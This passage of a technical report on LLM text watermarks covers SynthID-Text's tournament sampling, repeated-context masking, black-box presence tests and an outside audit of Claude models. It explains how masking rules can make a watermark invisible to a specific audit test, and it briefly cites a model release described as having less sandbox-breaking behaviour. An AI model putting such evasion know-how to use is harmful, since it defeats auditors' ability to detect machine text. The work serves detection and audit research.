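Lengthening the key sequence of a Fixed-Sampling watermark is equivalent to adding keys. When Liu and colleagues increased the length from 420 to 2,048, the Water-Probe score with three random words fell from 0.48 to 0.23, and the time to check one text rose from 38 seconds to 194. Water-Bag with eight keys took about a third of a second.

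## A watermark that switches off on repeated contexts

SynthID-Text also leaves some tokens unmarked, but it does so to protect the quality of the text, not to hide the watermark. It skips any token whose context has occurred before. Whether this defeats a presence test depends on whether the code counts the prompt as text that has already occurred.

### Keyed scores and a tournament

As Dathathri, See and colleagues explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), SynthID-Text picks each token in a knockout tournament:

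1. Hash the context with the watermark key to get a seed. In the published experiments, the context is the last four tokens.
2. Use the seed to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. Draw 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities, where m is the number of rounds. The same word can appear several times.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. Repeat with the next round's scores until one candidate is left.

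The published experiments generally use 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates per token. The software can avoid drawing them by computing the winner's probabilities directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. If a word has probability p before a round and score g in it, and r is the total probability of all words that score 1, its probability after the round is

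p(1 + g − r).

In the earlier example with four fruits, three rounds might go like this:

| Word | Start | Score | After round 1 | Score | After round 2 | Score | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 40% | 0 | 24% | 1 | 31% | 0 | 11% |
| pears | 30% | 1 | 48% | 1 | 61% | 1 | 83% |
| plums | 20% | 0 | 12% | 0 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| figs | 10% | 1 | 16% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 2% |

The entropy of the choice falls from 1.85 bits to 0.87, so later rounds add less evidence. Keyed detection recomputes the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

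A different context would produce different scores and might favour figs. Each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the factor 1 + g − r averages 1, and the probability of pears still averages 30 per cent over many contexts. This holds for any number of rounds as long as each match has two candidates. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two candidates per match, which makes the watermark stronger but distorts the text.

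### Why designers skip repeated contexts

The averaging fails if the same context recurs, because the key then produces the same scores and pears get 83 per cent each time. Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier research in which this repeated bias lowered text quality, for example by trapping the model in loops. They therefore adopted repeated-context masking, the rule that Cache-Augmented schemes use.

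*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem showing that masking extends the guarantee from single tokens to whole responses. Averaged over all keys, the watermarked model produces each possible response as often as the original model does. Google tested this version on about 20 million live Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

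A designer also has to decide how long to keep contexts in the history. Dathathri and colleagues let the history cover the last K responses and mostly set K to 1, so every response starts with an empty history. A longer history preserves more of the variety between responses, but it can weaken keyed detection and takes more computation.

K also affects which test an auditor can use. The Red-Green test sends the same digits up to 1,000 times, with ten verbs and 100 answers each. With K = 1, the watermark acts on all of those answers. If the history covered thousands of responses, only the first answer for each digit would carry the watermark, and the auditor would need something like the Cache-Augmented test instead.

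### Matching the length of the context

Even with K = 1, the Red-Green test can itself trigger the masking. In most Red-Green schemes, a run of digits longer than the watermark's context is harmless. In SynthID-Text, a longer run repeats the context before the model chooses the fruit, which triggers the masking. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore used exactly as many digits as the context length. Over 100 runs on Gemma-7B, the median p-value was 0.000.

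Desyatirikov varied the length of the run on Qwen2.5-3B, which treats each digit as one token. The watermark used a context of four tokens:

| Digits in the run | Last four tokens before the fruit | Watermark detected? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Verb, space, 3, 3 | No, the context changes with the verb |
| 3 | Space, 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, as before the fifth digit | No, the software skips the fruit |

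With five digits, S fell from 10 to 0, although the model and the key had not changed.

An auditor who does not know the context length can try several run lengths and look for the longest that works. Gloaguen and colleagues instead propose varying a digit in front of the run and lengthening the run until the digit no longer affects the choice of fruit. Desyatirikov found that this gives the correct length of four under the rule in their paper, but five under the rule in their released code.

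### When the prompt counts as already seen

The published test, which Desyatirikov calls the echo probe, has the model copy the digits from the prompt. This works with the reference code for SynthID-Text, which ignores the prompt when it records contexts. Desyatirikov's modified version, the prompt-aware variant, adds every four-token sequence in the prompt to the history before the model starts writing. It uses the same key and tournament as the reference code.

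He ran the echo probe on Qwen2.5-3B with ten answers per cell. To save computation, he generated one response per prompt and drew all ten answers from the model's exact probabilities at the position of the fruit. With the standard watermark, S was 9 and the p-value 0.0005. With the prompt-aware variant, S was 1 and the p-value 1.0, the same as for the model without a watermark.

When the model has copied "I ate 3333" and is about to choose a fruit, the software skips the watermark for that choice because the context 3333 is in the prompt. The first new context comes after the fruit, when the model has little left to decide. In an ordinary essay, few four-token sequences also appear in the prompt, so the watermark stays on almost everywhere.

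More answers cannot solve this. Random gaps only dilute the watermark's effect, so in a simple comparison of two proportions the auditor can make up for them with about 1/ε² times as many answers. The relevant marked share ε is the one at the word the auditor measures, which can be very different from that of the output as a whole:

| Rule | Marked share of all output | Marked share at the measured word | Answers needed, relative to always on |
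|---|---|---|---|
| Every second response unmarked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 5% of tokens unmarked at random | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| Prompt-aware masking, echo probe | Close to 1 for most tasks | 0 | No number is enough |

At ε = 0, the watermark has no effect to measure, so even a million answers would give an auditor only a very precise estimate of how the model behaves without it.

### Describing the digits instead of printing them

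The obvious remedy is to make the model produce a context that isn't in the prompt. Desyatirikov's described probe asks for "the number made of four copies of the digit 3", so the digits 3333 first appear in the response. His second redesign, the masking differential, uses the masking itself as the signal. It asks for two lines, each with a described number and a fruit, and compares two types of request:

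- In type A, both lines use the same digit, so the second fruit follows a repeated context and is unmarked.
- In type B, the first line uses a different digit, so the second fruit follows a new context and is marked.

If the model is watermarked, the second fruit should depend on the type of request. The statistic T adds up the differences between the two types over all digits, and shuffling the labels A and B gives the p-value. Because both lines are in the same response, the comparison still works if the provider changes keys between responses.

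The results on Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Version of the model | Described probe | Masking differential |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SynthID-Text | S = 8, p = 0.0005 | T = 35.6, p = 0.011 |
| Prompt-aware variant | S = 8, p = 0.0005 | T = 28.5, p = 0.011 |
| No watermark | S = 6, p = 0.0007 | T = 8.8, p = 0.30 |

The described probe detects both watermarks but also falsely detects one in the unwatermarked model. Naming a digit in the instruction apparently leads the model to associate it with a fruit, and three of the digits changed which fruit it chose most often. Without a watermark, the choice of fruit varied about twelve times as much between digits as it did with the echo probe. The wording may not explain all of that difference, because Desyatirikov also had to change the list of fruits. With the new wording, the model chose peaches almost every time from the original list.

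Replacing the noise estimate in Gloaguen and colleagues' code with the one in their paper removes the false positive (S = 2, p = 0.60), but it also removes the true positives. Both estimates use the same grid, and neither distinguishes columns caused by a watermark from columns caused by the model's own tendencies.

The masking differential gave the right answer for all three models. Its p-value of 0.011 is the lowest possible with the 500 shuffles Desyatirikov used, so it understates the evidence. After 7777, for example, the model chose cherries in all ten type A answers and plums in all ten type B answers. However, the test assumes that an unwatermarked model chooses the second fruit the same way whether the two numbers match or differ. That held for Qwen but not for Claude, where the test also rejected the null hypothesis for a model the provider listed as unmarked.

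### A number with spaces between its digits

The third redesign, the spaced probe, avoids naming a digit. It gives the model a number such as "4 7 3 8" to write without spaces, so the compact number first appears in the response. The nine numbers in the grid differ only in their last digit, which gives the model little reason to treat them differently.

This design also removes the need to match the context length. A number with varied digits does not repeat its own four-digit sequences the way 33333 does. When Desyatirikov used four-digit and eight-digit numbers of this kind in the echo probe, the standard watermark gave S = 10 for both.

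Qwen2.5-3B often miscopied the spaced numbers, which left 4 to 13 of the 90 cells empty. S was 0 for the prompt-aware variant, even though the fruit shares varied between digits about as much as with the standard watermark. Desyatirikov therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a larger model, and regenerated every response that contained the wrong number.

He reported S and a second measure, the range. It is the gap between the digits with the highest and lowest average probability of the target fruit, after removing the effect of the verb. The range comes from the model's exact probabilities and S from ten answers per cell:

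| Probe and length of number | Standard SynthID-Text | No watermark | Prompt-aware variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, 40 digits | 0.91, S = 10 | 0.10, S = 0 | 0.10, S = 2 |
| Spaced, 4 digits | 0.79, S = 10 | 0.36, S = 2 | 0.79, S = 9 |
| Spaced, 8 digits | 0.83, S = 4 | 0.41, S = 1 | 0.83, S = 3 |
| Spaced, 40 digits | 0.86, S = 8 | 0.59, S = 2 | 0.86, S = 9 |

Comparing the standard and prompt-aware columns gives the clearest evidence that masking caused the echo probe to fail. The prompt-aware variant behaves like an unwatermarked model when it copies the number from the prompt, but when it assembles the number itself, it responds to the digits in the same way as the standard version, with a correlation of 1.00. At eight digits, S is low because the model almost always chose the same fruit, not because of masking.

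The results in the column without a watermark are more troubling because they show the pattern that the Red-Green test attributes to a watermark. With a 40-digit spaced number, the unwatermarked model was 59 percentage points more likely to choose the target fruit after one final digit than after another, and this preference was similar across verbs. The preference was weaker with shorter numbers and almost absent when the model copied the number from the prompt.

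With ten answers per cell, S stayed at 2 or below for the unwatermarked model. Desyatirikov also simulated 50 answers per cell, using a stricter shuffle that moves values only within each verb's row, so differences between verbs cannot affect the p-value. The test still rejected the null hypothesis for the unwatermarked model in all five simulations, with S between 3 and 6, compared with 7 to 9 for the watermarked versions.

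More data doesn't solve this problem, because the model's preference is real and a larger sample only measures it more precisely. On Qwen3-8B, the sizes of S and the range still separate watermarked from unwatermarked models, but the p-value does not. An auditor would need to know how large a range the same model produces without its watermark, and an outsider usually has no unwatermarked copy to test.

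### Weak watermarks and predictable choices

A failed detection can also have causes that have nothing to do with masking. Desyatirikov simulated the echo probe on Qwen2.5-3B with different numbers of tournament rounds, each with its own key, and at different temperatures. The table shows how often the test found the standard watermark in 30 trials:

| Rounds | Temperature | Entropy of the choice | 3 answers per cell | 10 answers | 100 answers |
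|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.88 bits | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.79 bits | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.40 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.26 bits | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.19 bits | 33% | 87% | 100% |

When the choice is predictable, more answers improve detection, which rises from a third of trials to all of them in the last row. With only one round, even 1,000 answers per cell barely help, because the natural differences between verbs determine the threshold for a flag.

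The formula for the winner's probabilities shows why a second round matters so much. Qwen's most common fruit made up about 72 per cent of its answers. If the key scores that fruit 0 and the other three 1, one round lowers its share to 52 per cent, a shift of −0.9 in log odds. A second round with the same scores lowers it to 27 per cent, a total shift of −1.9.

The result for one round may partly reflect the particular key. All 30 trials drew their answers from the same set of probabilities, so they measure sampling noise but not variation between keys. A single round can raise the favourite from 72 to 92 per cent, a shift of +1.5, if the favourite is the only answer that scores 1. That happens for one context in 16, and another key might have produced it for one of the nine digits.

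### Gaps at random and gaps where the test measures

If a watermark is switched off at random, the word a test measures is no more likely to lose it than any other word. A rule based on context or entropy can switch it off at that word every time. The entropy condition that Gloaguen and colleagues added to Aaronson's scheme is another example of such a rule. A provider could therefore defeat a particular test while keeping the watermark on almost everywhere.

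A provider may use prompt-aware masking without intending to hide the watermark. Desyatirikov points out that it avoids marking a user's own words as machine-written when the model copies them. The gain may be modest, because the tournament has little influence on verbatim copying. A more practical reason is that a chatbot's earlier replies are usually included in the next prompt, so scanning the prompt extends the masking to the whole conversation. An outside auditor cannot distinguish these motives from an attempt to hide the watermark, and the test fails in the same way in each case.

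How much this weakens keyed detection depends on the task. An essay written from a one-line prompt loses almost no marked tokens, while a lightly corrected version of a long document could lose most of them, because nearly every context already appears in the original.

Prompt-aware masking should affect other presence tests in the same way if they have the model copy the context, as the fixed-opening version of Water-Probe and the Cache-Augmented test with its random string do. The random-opening version of Water-Probe has a better chance of detecting the watermark, since the model makes up the letter, number and animal. Desyatirikov implemented only the Red-Green test, so these predictions remain untested. For the Red-Green test, a negative result from the echo probe is evidence only against watermarks whose history ignores the prompt, and an outside auditor does not know whether a commercial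 model has that kind of watermark.

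## Testing Claude for a watermark from outside

Alongside his experiments on local models, Desyatirikov audited Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Between 6 and 13 September 2026, he ran the Red-Green test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said carried a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues may have found no watermarks in the commercial models of 2024 because those models had none, but a negative result on Fable 5.1 needs another explanation.

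### The marking duty and Anthropic's watermark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in the student newspaper New University that draws on the trade press. Marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act sets no measurable threshold for any of these. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to providing a detection system. Nemecek and colleagues put the number of signatories at about 190, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

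Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The watermark "isn't applied" where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =", so code generally carries less of it than other text. The software may skip every token below some entropy threshold, or a tournament may just have no effect when all the candidates are the same word. Anthropic has not disclosed which of the two is true.

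Anthropic has disclosed one other condition under which the watermark may be missing. By 3 December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Six older ones, including Haiku 4.5, "may not reliably carry" the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. Customers cannot change these settings on Opus 4.7 or later models, as Cornelißen notes in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026). The published method does not need this restriction, since Desyatirikov's local version worked at temperatures from 0.45 to 1.

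A detection service is available only as a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, media and independent researchers, and Desyatirikov had no access to it. He also did not know how long the watermark's context was, how many keys Anthropic used, or how the software treated repeated contexts.

### Ten configurations without a rejection

Fable 5.1 was the only watermarked model available through Anthropic's developer interface when the audit began. Desyatirikov used two older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as unwatermarked controls because Anthropic's table did not yet list a text watermark for either.

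He first had to find out how many tokens a run of digits covered. An outsider cannot see where Claude's tokens begin and end, but Anthropic offers a service that counts them. When he lengthened a number one digit at a time, the count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which suggests three digits per token. A run of 12 digits therefore covers six tokens, including a separate token for the space on either side. On Qwen, which gives every digit its own token, the same run would cover twice as many.

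He then tried ten configurations on Fable, with between 5 and 13 answers per cell. Most of them tested a possible reason for missing the watermark:

| Variation | Possible reason for a negative result |
|---|---|
| Runs of 6, 12 and 24 digits | The watermark's context is longer than the run |
| Six separate numbers of different lengths | The context consists of whole words, not tokens |
| Four nonsense words instead of digits | The software ignores digits |
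| Individual requests instead of a batch | Anthropic does not yet mark batch requests |
| A paragraph of 150 words before the sentence | The software marks only longer responses |
| A description of the digits | The software treats contexts in the prompt as already seen |

None of the ten tests rejected the null hypothesis. One was uninformative because the model answered "pears" in 612 of 628 responses. In the other nine, S never exceeded 2, compared with 9 or 10 for the local watermark at the same sample size. Predictable choices cannot explain this difference, because the choice of fruit had between 0.6 and 0.95 bits of entropy wherever Desyatirikov measured it.

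But in nine of the ten configurations, the model copied the context from the prompt, so these results rule out the reasons in the table only if the software ignores the prompt when it records contexts. The tenth configuration used described digits, with a context of at most six tokens and at most eight answers per cell.

### Why the masking differential failed on Claude

The masking differential, which compares a second choice of fruit after a repeated number with one after a new number, had given the right answer for all three versions of Qwen. On Claude it rejected every time, with 52 answers per cell:

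| Model | Marked? | Same or different number: T | Only the last digits repeat: T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 146.6 | 145.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | No | 80.2 | 84.2 |

All four p-values were 0.001, the lowest that 5,000 shuffles allow. The test rejected the null hypothesis just as strongly for an unmarked model, so it must be responding to something besides a watermark.

Desyatirikov traced the problem to the first line of the responses. Neither Claude model named the same fruit twice in a response, and the first fruit depended on the type of request. Fable began with bananas in 42 per cent of responses when the prompt asked for the same number twice, but in 13 per cent when it asked for two different numbers. Bananas could therefore appear on the second line in at most 58 per cent of same-number responses and 87 per cent of different-number responses. The difference in the first fruit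 arose before any context had been repeated, so masking could not have caused it.

The first fruit does not account for the whole effect. When Desyatirikov compared only responses that began with the same fruit, the type of request still influenced the second fruit on both models. He suggests using the same prompt for every response, letting the model choose the first digit and sorting the responses afterwards, but he did not try this.

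### A planned test with forty-digit numbers

The final design used the spaced probe, in which the model writes a spaced-out number without the spaces. The nine numbers each had 40 digits and differed only in the last digit. With the surrounding spaces, each number covered about 16 tokens. Plums, limes, dates and kiwis were chosen in a pilot because the choice among them had about one bit of entropy for each verb. To calculate the p-value, Desyatirikov shuffled values only within each verb's row.

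He wrote down a decision rule before collecting the data, although no outside body recorded the date. The test would count as a detection only if it met four conditions:

- The p-value for Fable was below 0.01.
- The p-value for Haiku was above 0.05.
- Neither model gave nearly the same answer every time.
- Refusals were not concentrated on particular numbers.

He added Sonnet 5 later as a second control. The results were:

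| Model | Responses | Requests refused | Released code's estimate | Paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4,965 | 44% | S = 4, p = 0.0005 | S = 4, p = 0.055 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5,850 | None | S = 1, p = 1.00 | S = 3, p = 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2,304 | None | S = 1, p = 1.00 | S = 1, p = 1.00 |

Fable met the first condition but not the last, so the planned decision was inconclusive. The p-value of 0.055 did not affect that decision, because the plan used the noise estimate from the released code. However, the p-value shows how much the rejection depends on the choice of estimate.

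Both estimates give S = 4 for Fable, so the difference in p-values must come from the shuffled grids. In the real grid, cells in the same column have similar values, which keeps the code's estimate low. Shuffling mixes high and low values into every column. This raises the estimate and the limit for a flag, so few shuffled grids reach an S of 4. The paper's estimate measures variation along each row, which shuffling within the row does not change, so more shuffled grids reach 4. Because S counts whole cells, a difference of one or two cells is enough to separate a p-value of 0.0005 from one of 0.055.

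Fable's choices shifted a lot with the final digit. It chose kiwis in 68 and 72 per cent of responses after a final digit of 1 or 2, but in only 19 to 24 per cent after a 3, 5 or 6. The range across digits was 0.57 for Fable, compared with 0.07 for Haiku and 0.12 for Sonnet.

### The refusals

Fable 5.1 runs behind a safety classifier, which blocked 3,875 of the 8,840 requests in this test, all in the cybersecurity category. In the first round, the number of blocked requests ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the final digit, far more variation than chance would produce.

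Selective blocking can imitate a watermark. If the classifier had blocked mainly responses that named kiwis after a final 3, few of the remaining responses with a final 3 would name kiwis, even if the model had no watermark.

Several checks make this unlikely. When Desyatirikov put the same numbers in the prompt without spaces, the classifier blocked none of 2,304 requests, although the possible answers were the same, so the classifier seems to react to the spacing in the prompt rather than the fruit in the answer. Cells with more refusals did not have systematically more or fewer kiwis, with a correlation of −0.03. The 73 cells in which the classifier blocked fewer than 30 per cent of requests still had a range of 0.55.

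Desyatirikov also drew 100 equal samples, each with 22 responses per cell from the eight best-covered verbs. The range stayed between 0.50 and 0.66, but the p-value fell below 0.01 in only 51 of the draws. The shift is therefore much more stable than the planned test's result. He chose these checks after seeing the data, so they cannot replace the failed condition.

Repeating the test on the next model, Fable 5.2, might lose fewer responses to cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer of these blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its products, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

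### Changing the number

In follow-up tests of where the shift came from, the range fell to 0.10 when Fable copied the compact number from the prompt, and the test no longer rejected the null hypothesis. Prompt-aware masking would have this effect, but so would a natural preference for certain digits. Unwatermarked Qwen3-8B has such a preference, and it nearly disappeared when that model copied the number.

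Changing the first 39 digits was more informative, because different final digits then favoured kiwis. The new pattern had a correlation of −0.34 with the old one. A model that simply associated a final 2 with kiwis should have continued to do so, whereas a watermark that derives its preferences from several preceding tokens would produce such a change. However, the planned test did not reject the null hypothesis on this grid, and the classifier blocked 37 per cent of the requests.

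Testing with shorter numbers could in principle show how long the watermark's context is. The test rejected the null hypothesis at 34 and 40 digits, which would limit the context to at most 14 tokens if the watermark caused the shift. At 28 and 31 digits the classifier blocked about half the requests, and at 25 the p-value was 0.059, so Desyatirikov could not determine the length.

### The siblings after Anthropic marked them

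By 8 November, Anthropic's table also listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as marked. On that day Desyatirikov sent both models the same prompts as in September. He also sent them to two newer models that Anthropic had marked from their release. The classifier blocked none of the requests.

| Model | Month | Listed as marked? | S | p | Range | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.53 |
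| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 4 | 0.016 | 0.47 | +0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | +0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | +0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | +0.89 |

The last column compares how the share of kiwis varies with the final digit. For Sonnet 5 in November, the pattern closely resembles Fable's. The figures are percentage points above or below the usual share for each verb:

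| Final digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | +23 | +27 | −27 | −7 | −30 | −22 | +16 | +9 | +10 |
| Sonnet 5, November | +20 | +8 | −24 | −21 | −27 | −5 | +21 | +16 | +12 |

With only nine digits, two unrelated patterns would have a correlation at least this far from zero about three times in 1,000. The models also appear to split the number into tokens the same way, so a shared key would favour the same fruits on both.

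Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence in the audit. None of its requests were blocked, so blocking cannot explain its new pattern, and a natural preference should already have appeared in September. The result was again formally inconclusive, because the new plan required a p-value below 0.01 and Sonnet's was 0.016. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else about the model between the two dates, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

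Haiku 4.5 showed no such change, and Desyatirikov does not explain why. New University, citing the technology site The Decoder, reports that Anthropic extended the watermark to Haiku 4.5 on 16 November, eight days after the second test. If so, Haiku was not yet watermarked when Desyatirikov tested it, and the negative result was correct. The rule about sampling settings is a less likely explanation, because Desyatirikov used the defaults.

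The same explanation slightly weakens the evidence from Sonnet. If the table listed Haiku before its watermark was active, an auditor cannot rely on the table for the date Sonnet received one. Cornelißen's list of the models that Anthropic was to watermark on 3 November includes neither Haiku nor Sonnet. Testing Haiku 4.5 again after 16 November would show whether the pattern appears there too.

Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation for the shift on Fable. The evidence, mainly what happened to Sonnet 5, supports him, but it comes from a comparison he could not control.

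### What a result can show about a deployed model

A negative result is stronger evidence against a watermark when the test has more power. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 per cent probability that there is a watermark and uses a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The test had a power of 93 per cent on the local watermark at 0.26 bits of entropy and ten answers per cell. With that power, a negative result lowers the probability of a watermark to about 7 per cent. With a power of 50 per cent, the probability falls only to 34 per cent. If the software never marks the word that the test measures, the power equals the false positive rate and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

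When the provider does not disclose its switching rules, the auditor cannot know which case applies. For example, in two of Desyatirikov's pilots, Fable wrote out 24 or 40 copies of a digit that the prompt only described. Prompt-aware masking should not have hidden the watermark, but both tests were negative. He estimates that the power at those sample sizes was close to one half.

A negative result also applies only to the service that the auditor tested. New University reports that OpenAI planned to have its watermark on by default for ChatGPT users in the EU but off for customers of its developer interface. An auditor who tested only the developer interface could correctly find no watermark while ChatGPT users in the EU received watermarked text.

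A rejection needs a good control to be convincing, because unwatermarked Qwen3-8B had a range as large as Fable's. Unwatermarked models from the same family are better controls than an unrelated open model, but their preferences may differ from those of the model being tested. Comparing Sonnet 5 with its own earlier answers avoids that problem.

If the watermark caused the whole shift, the size of the shift sets a minimum for ε, the share of responses that were marked. Suppose the provider chooses the unmarked responses at random. Those responses would name kiwis equally often after every final digit, so only the marked ones can create a gap between digits. The gap therefore cannot exceed ε, even if the watermark always selects kiwis after one digit and never after another. Fable's range of 0.57, with a lower confidence limit of 0.53, implies that Anthropic marked more than half of those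 responses at the measured word. For Sonnet 5 in November, the minimum is about 47 per cent.

The true share could be anywhere between these minimums and 100 per cent. Neither minimum applies to other kinds of output, such as code, where an entropy threshold might switch off most of the watermark.

Desyatirikov turns the problems he encountered into a checklist for later audits. Before collecting data, an auditor should validate the complete test on a known watermark, find controls from the same model family, and work out how the tokenizer divides the context. The prompt must not reveal which condition is being compared. The auditor should then check that the model varies its answers within each cell, that refusals and badly formatted answers do not cluster, and that a single unusual number does not cause the whole effect. With any conclusion, the auditor should state the assumptions made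 about keys, context length and the treatment of the prompt.

### What access would settle

Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's assurances about its watermark or most of the objections from users. They consider this a more serious failure of governance than watermarking itself. They distinguish evidence about SynthID-Text, which anyone can test on an open model, from evidence about the version that Anthropic runs. The only assurance they found that outsiders could check on Claude directly is that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and inspections so far are consistent with it.

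Their own experiment used the public version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark changed the measured quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, it made no measurable difference to Gemma's success rate and lowered Llama's from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent. Keyed detection barely worked on the code. Given one marked and one unmarked sample, the detector would have ranked the marked one higher only 55 to 57 per cent of the time.

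These results give a provider a reason to stop watermarking code, where the watermark may do some harm and is hard to detect anyway. Nemecek and colleagues warn that a provider could do this without anyone outside noticing, although the marking duty covers code as well. They propose five remedies:

| Requirement | Who could provide it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports scores | The provider | Effects on quality, and how well the watermark survives editing |
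| Disclosure of the watermark's strength, any entropy threshold, and the share of output below it | The provider | How much of each kind of output is marked |
| Independent audits of keys and detection | An accredited auditor, which does not yet exist | Whether keys identify customers, and how often the detector is wrong |
| A shared evaluation protocol | Standards bodies or the European Commission | Whether results from different providers are comparable |
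| A common interface for detection | The signatories of the Code of Practice | How to check text that has passed through several models |

Matched outputs would also resolve the main uncertainty in Desyatirikov's audit. If Anthropic ran his prompts on Fable 5.1 with the watermark off, a digit pattern caused by the watermark would disappear, while one that came from the model would remain. Nemecek and colleagues say producing such outputs requires only a configuration flag.

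An auditor may be able to approximate this comparison without Anthropic's help. On the six older models, setting the temperature slightly away from the default should hardly change the model's word choices but may switch off the watermark. If a digit pattern appeared at the default and disappeared after this small change, a natural preference for certain digits would not explain it well. If the pattern persisted, the result would be less clear, because Anthropic says only that the watermark may be unreliable at other settings.

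Access to the detector would be of limited help. Each response in the audit is one short sentence in which almost everything except the fruit is fixed, and Anthropic warns that very short passages may carry too little signal. Testing longer responses with the detector could establish that Fable is watermarked, but not that the watermark caused the digit pattern.

Presence tests would be more informative if the provider disclosed the watermark's configuration. An auditor who knew the context length, any entropy threshold and how the prompt is treated could design a test with known power, and a negative result would then count against the provider's claim. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the watermark's strength and entropy threshold would not make it easier to remove, because successful attacks such as paraphrasing do not use this information. Their argument does not cover forgery,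 where an attacker has to learn which words the watermark makes more likely and might benefit from knowing the context length.

Nemecek and colleagues are most pessimistic about testing whether the watermark identifies customers. If Anthropic gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text by checking which key matched, and they maintain that no external test could reveal this. Presence tests may be a partial exception, because two customers could run the same grid from separate accounts and compare their digit patterns. Entirely separate keys should produce unrelated patterns, while a close match would suggest that the accounts share at least most of their key material. Anthropic could still use a small part of the key to identify customers, and only an audit of its key management could rule this out.

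## Keyed detection when some tokens in a text are unmarked

A presence test can fail because the one word it measures is unmarked. Keyed detection adds up evidence from a whole text, so scattered unmarked tokens only weaken the signal, and a longer text can compensate.

### Half the marks, four times the text

For a Red-Green watermark, the size of the loss follows from the green count. Let ε be the share of tokens in the text that carry the watermark, γ the green share of the vocabulary, and g the share of marked tokens that turn out green. Unmarked tokens land on green at the rate γ, just as human writing does. A text of n tokens should therefore contain

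n[εg + (1 − ε)γ] = n[γ + ε(g − γ)]

green tokens. Subtracting the γn green tokens that chance would produce and dividing by the standard deviation gives the expected z-score:

z = ε(g − γ)√n / √(γ(1 − γ)).

The score is proportional to ε but only to the square root of n. If ε falls by half, the text must be four times as long to reach the same score. In general it must be 1/ε² times as long, as with Fixed-Sampling watermarks. With γ = 0.25 and g = 0.5, the formula gives:

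| Marked share ε | Expected z at 200 tokens | Tokens for an expected z of 4 | Tokens to detect 95% of texts at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 48 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 192 | 409 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 768 | 1,593 |

The last column is more practical. Green counts vary from text to text, so the detector misses about half the texts when the expected z equals the threshold.

The formula contains ε and g only in the product ε(g − γ), so the green count cannot show how much of a text is marked. If 37.5 per cent of tokens are green, the software may have marked half of the text's tokens with g = 0.5, or all of them with a weaker boost and g = 0.375. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Red-Green schemes in general. It also shows that the marked share can be recovered from the distribution of scores when a watermark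 gives each token a score on a continuous scale.

### Knowing which tokens are marked

The same rule applies to Aaronson's watermark. In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) considers a model whose next word is certain most of the time and otherwise an even choice between two words. The certain words carry no signal even with the watermark on, so the text behaves as if only a fraction β of its words were marked. The length needed for detection grows as 1/β², apart from logarithmic factors. Lattimore also proves, for a simplified model of text, that no detector can do much better without information about the model's probabilities.

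A detector that knows which tokens carry the signal can ignore the others. In the Red-Green case it then counts green tokens among only εn positions, and the expected score becomes

z = (g − γ)√(εn) / √(γ(1 − γ)).

The required length now grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². In the example, a text with a quarter of its tokens marked needs 192 tokens instead of 768 to reach an expected z of 4.

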